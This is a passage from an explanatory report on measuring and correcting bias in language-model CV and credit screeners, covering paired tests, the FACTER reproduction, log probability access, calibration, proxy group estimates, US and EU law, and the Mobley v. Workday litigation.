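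Other measures extend the paired test. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) considers five features of a response: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model passes if, for every possible combination h of these features,

P(h | prompt mentions group A) = P(h | prompt mentions group B)

when the rest of the prompt is the same. The wording can vary as long as the substance doesn't. This is a sensible requirement for summaries of CVs, but it asks too much where the group matters to the right answer, as it often does in medicine.

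*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) states a similar requirement and adds one for the opposite direction, where the prompt mentions something associated with a group and the model fills in the group. A model fails this second requirement if it systematically continues "The doctor is likely a" with "man". An employer that deletes names should check for this, because the model may call an anonymous engineer "he" in its summary and pass that assumption on to the recruiter.

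Stories and other open-ended text are harder to assess because no list of features covers everything that might change. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes an experiment by Lucy and Bamman in which changing a character's gender in the prompt drastically altered the topics of GPT-3's stories. Software can measure such changes by converting each text into an embedding and calculating the distance between the embeddings. Because two answers to the same prompt also differ by chance, the operator needs to compare the distance between the versions for group A and group B with the distance between repeated answers for the same group.

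### Revising and filtering the output

Some systems check each answer and change the instructions when they find a problem. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025) designed one for film recommendations, *FACTER*, and reported up to 95.5% fewer fairness violations, with little loss of quality and no retraining. FACTER scores each list of recommendations on both how far it is from what the user went on to watch and how far it is from the lists for users with similar histories but different gender, age or occupation. A score above a threshold counts as a violation. If the same pattern keeps appearing, such as romance films for women, FACTER adds an instruction to avoid it.

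FACTER also changes the threshold after each violation:

new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × score of the violation

A violation always scores above the current threshold, so every violation raises the threshold. If the threshold is 1.00 and a list scores 1.50, the threshold rises to 1.025. This makes it easier for later lists to pass, even if the recommendations don't improve.

Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the system and found that this explained most of the apparent progress. These are their results with Llama 3 8B:

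| Measure | MovieLens, no fairness method | MovieLens, FACTER | Amazon, no fairness method | Amazon, FACTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, moving threshold | – | 9.0 | – | 3.0 |
| Violations, fixed threshold | 42.7 | 35.3 | 107.7 | 110.7 |
| Change in recommendations when the user's group changes | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.879 | 0.922 |

With a fixed threshold, violations fell slightly on one dataset and rose slightly on the other. On both datasets, recommendations became more sensitive to the user's group, although the original paper had reported the reverse. The added instructions also seemed to backfire, since among the violations, the part of the score that measures differences between similar users rose from 0.87 to 1.28 over three rounds.

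The quality of the recommendations did not replicate either. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the original paper reported 0.445 for FACTER on MovieLens, and the reproduction got 0.029. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to missing details about which films counted as correct, and they don't regard their result as a refutation. When they gave the model a list of 40 films to rank, quality rose to 0.438. In that version, a fixed fairness instruction did about as well as FACTER's repeated revisions. The Amazon data had no demographic information, so both teams assigned it artificially, and those results are not evidence about real groups.

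A simpler output filter reads each text and blocks or rewrites anything objectionable. It can catch slurs, explicit stereotypes and remarks about an applicant's age or family plans, but not a bias that doesn't show in the wording. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the models' stated reasoning in tests where the decisions were clearly biased, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Even when a filter finds a biased remark, rewriting it doesn't change the applicant's rating.

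A filter that compares answers can do more. The vendor's software could run each CV a second time under a name from another group and send the CV to a recruiter if the decision changes. That would have flagged all 63 CVs. But it would miss any bias linked to details that are the same in both versions, such as the college or the languages.

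## Whether operators have the scores, the group data and the legal permission

Score correction requires more from an operator than changing a prompt does. To set a separate cutoff for each group, the employer needs a score for every applicant, a record of every applicant's group, and the legal right to apply different cutoffs. The screener also has to stay the same long enough for cutoffs set on past cases to suit new ones. Some operators can meet all of these conditions, but a US employer usually can't, because federal law forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

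### Which hosted models still return scores

An operator usually gets a score by asking the model a yes-or-no question and reading the log probability of "yes". OpenAI provides log probabilities only when the model answers without reasoning first, and its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026.

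Requests for word probabilities sometimes fail when they should work. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got server errors from several GPT-5 models when they requested the probabilities of two or more alternative words, although the probability of the chosen word came back. According to a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the list of log probabilities came back empty when the developer also required the answer in a fixed format. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the chosen word is nearly enough, because if the model answered "no" with a probability of 0.7, "yes" can have at most 0.3. But the method of Xian and colleagues asks the model to choose among several groups, so it needs the probability of every option.

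Google introduced log probabilities on its cloud platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Users later reported that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities and that this is intended (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

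It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns log probabilities. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still describes the log probability fields but doesn't list the models that support them. Google's newer Interactions interface lacks these fields, as LossFunctionary points out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that this model, too, rejected their requests.

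Anthropic lets customers call its models with software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. The page refers customers to Anthropic's native interface for several other missing features, but not for log probabilities.

An employer that wants scores from a hosted model can use GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, but can't get them from most of the strongest models. An operator or vendor that runs an open-weight model can always compute the scores.

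Log probabilities would be less useful in a reasoning model anyway, because the log probability of the final word doesn't measure how much the answer varies between attempts. The model writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning usually determines the answer, so "yes" gets a probability close to 1 even if a second attempt would have ended in "no".

### Asking repeatedly, or asking for a number

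An employer without log probabilities can count repeated answers instead. If the model says yes with probability p, the share of yes answers in n attempts has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an applicant's true probability of a yes is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.16 with ten attempts and 0.05 with a hundred. An employer that selects everyone with at least six yes answers out of ten has a 38% chance of selecting this applicant. A hundred attempts would reduce the role of luck, but would require 150,000 answers per hiring round for 1,500 applicants. A reasoning model reasons again for each answer, so repeated attempts capture the uncertainty that log probabilities miss, but the employer pays for the reasoning each time.

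Counting also works badly when the model is confident. An applicant for whom the model has a 0.99 probability of answering yes will usually get ten yes answers out of ten, and so will most applicants at 0.95. Log probabilities would separate these applicants, but the counts leave them tied, and the employer can break the tie only at random.

The price of repeated answers depends on the interface. Google Cloud charges for the input only once when a customer requests several answers in one call, which saves a lot when the input is a long CV and the answer is one word, but this feature is still in preview. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per call. With newer Claude models, it also rejects any temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) below 1. This doesn't distort the count, because a lower temperature would exaggerate how often the model gives its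 most likely answer. But the employer can't use a low temperature to make individual decisions more repeatable.

Alternatively, the operator can prompt the model for a probability, which takes only a single call. But models tend to give round numbers, so many applicants get the same score. The accuracy of these probabilities is also disputed.

### Whether the scores match reality

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the calibration of such scores in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*. They turned US census records into short descriptions and asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about each person, such as whether their income was above $50,000. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so even a perfect model could only give a probability.

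The log probabilities strongly predicted who was likelier to have a high income, but they were poorly calibrated. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, were too uncertain. Models trained further to follow instructions were too confident, and gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the outcome was hard to predict. Most hosted models have had this further training. Asking instruction-trained models to state a probability in words substantially improved their calibration.

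This does not necessarily conflict with *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, which found stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because calibration and separation are different properties. If 40% of applicants would do the job well, a model that assigns every applicant a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between them.

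For separate cutoffs, only the ranking of the scores matters. The cutoffs are set from past cases, so halving every score would halve them too and leave the decisions unchanged. An operator with past outcomes can also correct poor calibration by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, but the curve cannot supply a ranking that the scores lack. Such an operator therefore has reason to prefer overconfident log probabilities to well-calibrated round numbers. An operator without outcomes has to trust a cutoff fixed in advance, such as an 82% chance of repayment, and poor calibration then leads directly to wrong decisions.

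Reasoning may improve the calibration of the probabilities a model states. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the tests used questions with known answers, and a model can be well calibrated about facts but not about which applicants will do well.

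### Why operators lack group data

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness and found that practitioners often couldn't get the demographic data they needed. An employer can invite applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form, but some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. The vendor may have no contact with applicants.

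Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are an exception because they must collect this information for monitoring. Other lenders may ask as part of a self-test, a check of their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is optional. Mortgage lenders can therefore measure gaps between groups directly, while credit card companies usually have to estimate them.

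EU data protection law prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, with limited exceptions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. It applies only if the work strictly requires sensitive data and could not be done with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. Whoever uses the exception must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so an employer can study a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules.

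The exception in the 2024 text of Article 10(5) covers "providers", which in the AI Act means whoever develops the high-risk system and puts it on the market. For the CV screener, that is the vendor, so the exception does not cover the employer, even though the employer is the one with the applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers, such as the employer. An employer that wants to rely on it would need to check whether the current text includes deployers.

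### Guessing groups from names and addresses

Operators without group data can estimate it. The best-known method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 60% belong to group A. Suppose also that 3% of group B and 1% of group A live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A, so the applicant has a two-thirds chance of belonging to group B. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. Operators can estimate sex from first names in the same way.

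Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. In the hiring round from the first section, the tool selected 30% of group A and 21% of group B. If a proxy assigned 20% of each group to the other group, regardless of who was selected, the measured rates would be 29% and 24%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.83, and the tool would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

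Mistakes that are related to selection can have the opposite effect. Suppose the applicants from one neighbourhood, most of them in group B, do badly with the screener whatever their group:

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the neighbourhood | 50, of whom 6 selected | 200, of whom 24 selected |
| Elsewhere | 950, of whom 294 selected | 300, of whom 81 selected |

An employer that counts everyone in the neighbourhood as group B and everyone else as group A will find selection rates of 12% for group B and 30% for group A. The measured gap is 18 percentage points, twice the true gap of nine.

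Using probabilities instead of fixed labels avoids this particular exaggeration. Group B makes up 80% of applicants in the neighbourhood and 24% elsewhere, so the employer can count each person as partly in each group. The estimated rates are then 22.8% for group B and 29.1% for group A, a gap of 6.3 points, which is too small. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out the size of this error in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. For group B, it equals

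estimated rate − true rate = −C / share of applicants in B

where C is the average covariance between belonging to group B and being selected, among people with the same proxy. Here C is −0.006, because outside the neighbourhood the screener selects 27% of group B but 31% of group A. Dividing by group B's share of one third gives the error of 1.8 points.

An employer can't calculate C without knowing people's real groups. It could ask a random sample of applicants and check the proxy against their answers, so far fewer people would have to disclose sensitive data. In Europe, even the proxy's estimates may count as sensitive data, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic gets the same protection as a direct record. This is also a problem for Xian and colleagues' method if the model has to guess each applicant's ethnicity.

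*Equalized Odds Postprocessing under Imperfect Group Information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2020) shows that the method of Hardt and colleagues can still reduce the difference in error rates when the group data is inaccurate, if the errors in that data meet certain conditions. But the operator would be applying different cutoffs to people based on a guess about their group, and someone in group B whom the proxy places in group A would face the stricter cutoff.

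### The US ban on separate cutoffs

In the US, even an employer with perfect scores and complete group data can't freely use them to correct results by group. Title VII, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this provision in 1991, after the US Employment Service had been converting aptitude test scores into percentiles within racial groups, so the same raw score could give applicants of different races different percentiles.

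This provision plainly covers separate cutoffs for group A and group B. It has no exception for good intentions or for adjustments that make scores more accurate. Suppose group B applicants who score 0.55 do the job as well as group A applicants who score 0.62. The provision would still forbid different cutoffs, even though a statistician would consider them a correction to a faulty measure.

The argument that an AI rating of a CV is not a "test" would be a weak basis for an employer's hiring system, even though the provision doesn't define the word. A tool that scores applicants and rejects those below a cutoff works much like a test, and Title VII also has a general ban on treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

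Concern about disparate impact doesn't give the employer unlimited discretion either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have qualified for promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026, which rejects the EEOC's reading of that liability, makes a defence based on fear of such liability less likely to persuade federal enforcers.

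The provision concerns employment, but lenders have a similar problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, which very likely rules out a lower cutoff for one racial group. The EU has no exact equivalent of the US provision, but its courts limit preferential treatment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not make every correction lawful.

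### Corrections with one rule for everyone

Several corrections avoid separate cutoffs:

| Correction | Group data needed to set it up | Group used in each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| One more lenient cutoff for everyone | Only to measure the gap | No |
| A model or prompt with a smaller gap | Only to measure the gap | No |
| Average of scores under names from both groups | No | No |
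| Group-blind rule | Yes | Not directly, but often through a guess |

A more lenient cutoff is the simplest option. In the earlier example with three score bands, selecting only the high band gives an impact ratio of 0.71. Selecting both the high and middle bands raises it to 0.92, because the tool then selects 65% of group A and 60% of group B. Accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%, and the number of people selected more than doubles. That may be acceptable if the tool is only used to choose which CVs a recruiter will read, but it does not help an employer with a fixed number of jobs to fill.

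Courts have accepted some changes that apply to everyone. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld a police exam that the county had designed to reduce adverse impact on Black candidates and had scored the same way for all candidates. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares models on past cases and fixes its choice before applications arrive is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that rewrites its prompt after seeing this year's selection rates.

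A group-blind rule is harder to defend because it works best when the model can guess each applicant's group, and a court could regard that as an indirect decision based on race. Avoiding separate cutoffs removes the most obvious violation, but it doesn't settle whether a correction designed to change a racial group's results is lawful. Measuring the gap, unlike correcting it, doesn't change anyone's result.

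### When the model changes

A correction is tuned to the scores of one model version. Suppose the employer, in a country that allows it, sets cutoffs of 0.62 for group A and 0.55 for group B, so that the tool selects 30% of each. The provider then replaces the model with one that scores the two groups alike. In both groups, 30% of applicants score above 0.62 and 38% above 0.55. With the old cutoffs, the tool now selects 30% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.79. The correction has created a gap in the other direction, although the new model is fairer than the old one.

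The switch can happen without any action by the operator. Google Cloud offers aliases, model names that automatically point to the latest stable version. An operator with a correction in place should request a specific version instead, so that it can choose when to move. (The section on audits covers changes that a provider doesn't announce.)

Providers eventually retire each model version, and operators can't always plan around the published schedule. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, only three months before their shutdown. According to a user in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one Google page listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model and another listed none. Operators also have many successors to evaluate. Google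 Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list three Gemini 4 models released between 10 and 18 November.

A replacement model may not provide scores. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* used log probabilities to judge how far to trust GPT-4o's answers, but lost access to them after moving to GPT-5 mini. An operator whose correction depends on scores should check that a new model provides them before comparing anything else.

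The employer can calculate new cutoffs without collecting new outcomes. While the old model is still available, it can run its old applications through the new model and match the new scores to the outcomes it already knows. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching, and an employer can make that comparison separately for each group. The quality of the new cutoffs depends on how many cases the employer has kept. With only 50 applicants from group B known to have done well, an estimated true positive rate of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

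To refit its correction each time the model changes, a vendor has to keep old CVs, outcomes and group labels for as long as the system is in use. This conflicts with the condition in Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act that sensitive data be deleted once the bias has been corrected. A vendor that complies may have to collect the data again when the next model arrives.

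## Who is responsible for a third party's model

An employer that lacks scores, group data or permission to use separate cutoffs can do little to correct a model that another company built. It might reasonably expect the provider to be responsible for the unfairness it cannot correct. Researchers disagree about how much of this responsibility a provider can take on, and lawmakers have divided it between providers and employers in different ways.

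### Why fairness may belong to the use

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can build a general-purpose language model that satisfies group fairness. Their main reason is that one model serves many populations, and a rule that is fair in one can be unfair in another. They cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population it might be applied to.

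Whether a screener satisfies demographic parity depends on the population it screens. Suppose a screener selects everyone with a certain certificate. In a city where 30% of both groups hold the certificate, the selection rates are equal. In a city where 30% of group A and 15% of group B hold it, the impact ratio is 0.5. Any screener that treats two kinds of CV differently can fail in this way, because everyone in group A could have the first kind and everyone in group B the second. Only a screener that gives every CV the same chance would satisfy demographic parity everywhere, and it would be useless for choosing between candidates.

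Different uses also need different information. A lender may want a model that has no information about an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need one that takes sex and pregnancy into account. Anthis and colleagues doubt that current methods can remove such information for one task and leave it intact for others.

Models that are each fair on their own can produce an unfair system when combined. Suppose the employer adds a video interview tool from a second vendor and requires applicants to pass both tools. Each tool passes 50 of every 100 applicants in each group. If the tools mostly agree about group A but often disagree about group B, 40 of every 100 applicants from group A might pass both, but only 20 from group B. Each vendor can truthfully report equal selection rates, but the combined impact ratio is 0.5, and only the employer has the data to calculate it.

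These arguments rule out a guarantee of fairness, but providers may still be able to reduce bias. Anthis and colleagues did not develop their claims mathematically, and they leave open how closely a real model could approach fairness. Their population argument applies to group statistics, not to paired tests, because a model that gives a CV the same rating under any name will do so in every city. But Karvonen and Marks found that the gap in paired tests changed when they added details about the employer to the prompt, so an operator still has to check in its own setting that ratings don't change with the name.

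### Disclosure from providers, measurement by operators

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) accept that fairness depends on context and ask what each company can usefully do when the provider doesn't know the context. They wouldn't require a model to meet a fixed standard such as the four-fifths rule. They also doubt that a provider can simply remove bias from a model. For example, a model that has lost the ability to produce racist language may no longer recognise the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

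Raman and colleagues ask providers to research which biases survive fine-tuning and how a provider's choices affect its customers' results. They also ask providers to disclose which operators use a model and in which fields. When a hiring tool discriminates, the cause may be the model, the vendor's changes or the way the employer uses it, and without this information each company can blame another. They don't ask providers to publish their training data or fine-tuning methods, partly because nobody yet knows how to interpret either.

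Supply-chain disclosure would also show how many employers rely on the same model. Suppose someone from group B applies to ten employers, each of which selects 21% of applicants from that group. If the ten employers' tools produce independent results, the applicant has about a 9% chance of being rejected everywhere. If all ten employers use one model that gives the same result each time, the chance is 79%. No single employer could detect this from its own selection rates.

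Raman and colleagues want operators to provide data on users' social groups, information about what the system is for, and thorough evaluation. They recommend that both insiders and outsiders test the system before and after deployment, on real and artificial cases. For instance, the employer could run old applications through a screener before buying it, and later let an outside auditor examine real decisions. Access to the demographic data could be limited to auditors and public agencies.

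This plan leaves most of the measuring to operators, and many of them would struggle to do it well. With 200 applicants from one group and 100 from the other, the employer in the first section couldn't distinguish a ratio of 0.70 from chance. Disclosure alone also doesn't correct anything, and Raman and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee accountability.

### The case for making duties follow control

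The opposing view is that duties should follow control, which lies mainly with the provider. The provider chose the training data, it alone can change the weights of a proprietary model, and it decides when to replace the model. Unless the provider removes a bias from the model, thousands of operators each have to find and correct that bias with less data and less skill. If the law holds only operators responsible, the provider has little financial reason to remove even a bias that would be cheap to fix.

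The evidence is mixed on who is responsible for bias in a third party's model. Karvonen and Marks's edit to the model's activations reduced bias where anti-bias instructions failed, and only the provider could make that edit to a hosted model. But Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in the original model made little difference to bias after fine-tuning.

The provider doesn't control the final decision either. In the example with three score bands, a more lenient cutoff raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.92, and only the employer could have chosen that cutoff. The principle that duties follow control therefore also leads to dividing them. Each company would answer for the part it controls and would have to give the others the information they need to do the same. Raman and colleagues take a similar position. They want providers held to strong standards and say that sharing responsibility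 should not absolve providers.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for each of the three companies. Confusingly, it calls two of them providers, including the vendor, which is the provider of a "high-risk AI system". Tools for assessing creditworthiness are also high-risk.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main article | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
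| Provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 10, with others | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Deployer | 26 | 2 December 2027 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

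Tools that are on the market before these dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A screener built on a hosted model may not stay exempt for long, because its vendor will have to switch models when the provider retires the old one. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

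Article 10 requires the vendor to detect, prevent and correct biases in its data that could lead to discrimination. This is difficult for a vendor that rents its model and never sees the provider's training data. If a vendor develops a system without using techniques that involve training a model, Article 10 covers only the testing data. A vendor that only writes prompts might argue that this exception applies, but a regulator could reply that the system still depends on a trained model.

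The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers' representatives and applicants that it uses the tool. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

None of these duties explicitly requires the employer to compare selection rates between groups. The employer must monitor the tool based on the vendor's instructions, so what it checks depends partly on them. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. An employer that finds a large gap may therefore have to suspend the tool, which gives a less careful employer a reason not to check for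 one. The Digital Omnibus removes one obstacle with its new Article 4a, which replaces Article 10(5) and also allows operators to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to.

Article 27 also requires public bodies and lenders that score people's creditworthiness to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, but this duty doesn't apply to most private employers.

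### When an operator takes on the vendor's duties

An operator can become the legal provider of a high-risk system without selling anything. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the amended text, lists three ways for this to happen:

- The operator puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

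An employer that writes a prompt telling a general-purpose chatbot to rate CVs probably falls under the last of these. It would then have to do what a vendor must do, which includes technical documentation, risk management and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). An employer that builds a screener on an open-weight model for its own use is in much the same position, because the Act also treats anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name as a provider.

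Retraining or correcting a vendor's tool can have the same result if the modification is substantial, meaning that the vendor's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the tool's compliance or changes its purpose. An employer that wants to adjust cutoffs can reduce this risk by asking the vendor to cover such adjustments in its assessment. Retraining can in principle also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own applications will use far less.

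When a company takes over the vendor's role, the original vendor must give it technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and provide technical access for testing. The original vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use can be enough, so an employer should read those terms before building anything.

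### What information has to reach the operator

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. This documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model, the origin of the training data and the methods used to select and clean it, but not the results of bias tests. The Act also requires providers to document their methods of detecting bias in the data, but in separate documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes an exception to these documentation duties for models under free and open-source licences.

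A vendor that doesn't get the required documentation can complain to the Commission, which announced the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An employer that only uses a finished tool is not a downstream provider, so it can't use this channel.

Article 25 gives the vendor a stronger basis for demanding bias information. The vendor and its model supplier must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the vendor will get, and this must be enough for the vendor to comply fully with the Act. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. In 2026, the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

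Article 13 requires the vendor to give the employer instructions for use that describe the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This is the closest the Act comes to giving operators the numbers they need, but the words "where appropriate" let vendors argue that they don't have to report performance by group.

European discrimination law already applies while these duties are pending. An employer can be liable for indirect discrimination no matter who built its tool. Data protection law can also apply to a company that only supplies scores. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the agency's customers rely heavily on it.

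### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case also concerns a company that supplies assessments to others. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting software and, according to the complaint, didn't get any of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and what evidence the parties have to share, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

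Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, but doesn't mention software vendors. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). But the court found it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, and repeated the reasoning in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The plaintiff, Mobley, had alleged that employers handed over "traditional hiring functions", such as rejecting applicants, and that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

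This reasoning could apply to any vendor whose tool recommends or rejects applicants. It would be harder to apply to the provider of the underlying model, which processes whatever prompt the vendor sends and may not know that it contains a CV.

The 2025 order provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. People can join if they were at least 40, applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were denied an employment recommendation. Workday speculated that this group could include hundreds of millions of people. It also objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, and that employers can turn its AI features off or ignore them. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court replied that a system can take part in a decision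 without automatically rejecting anyone, and that the central question, whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, is the same for everyone in the group.

The order decided very little about the facts. At this stage the court asks roughly whether the allegations are plausible, and the only consequence is that potential members receive notice of the case. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective after both sides gather evidence.

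In 2026 the court ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. It also struck out a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports. The agency theory therefore remains central.

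### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They asked Workday for its bias tests and its customers' applicant data. On 29 May 2026 the court refused both requests.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done to provide legal advice. Workday had said in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the court held that this didn't waive the privilege. Workday didn't have to produce the applicant data because it didn't have legal control over it. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content".

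The plaintiffs therefore have to get the data from the employers, some of which responded to subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Raman and colleagues expected this kind of deadlock when no company has a clear duty to disclose. The plaintiffs also slowed the case themselves. According to an order published by Justia, their lawyers apparently left whole volumes of documents unread for months.

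The plaintiffs won access to demographic reports that Workday had prepared for federal agencies about its own workforce and hiring. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the court considered these reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities.

Article 77 of the AI Act will give equality bodies in the EU another way to get evidence. They will be able to ask the market surveillance authority for documentation created under the Act, and the authority can demand it from the vendor or the employer.

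### The federal retreat

Private cases like this matter more now because federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Executive Order 14281 made such enforcement a low priority in April 2025. That September, the EEOC moved to close the disparate impact complaints it was still investigating, and in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the agency's view of the law. The EEOC had done little about AI even before then. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief in support of Mobley.

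In 2023 the EEOC advised employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had assured them it was fair. The agency has since taken that guidance down, but the law it interpreted is still in force, and applicants can still sue under that law.

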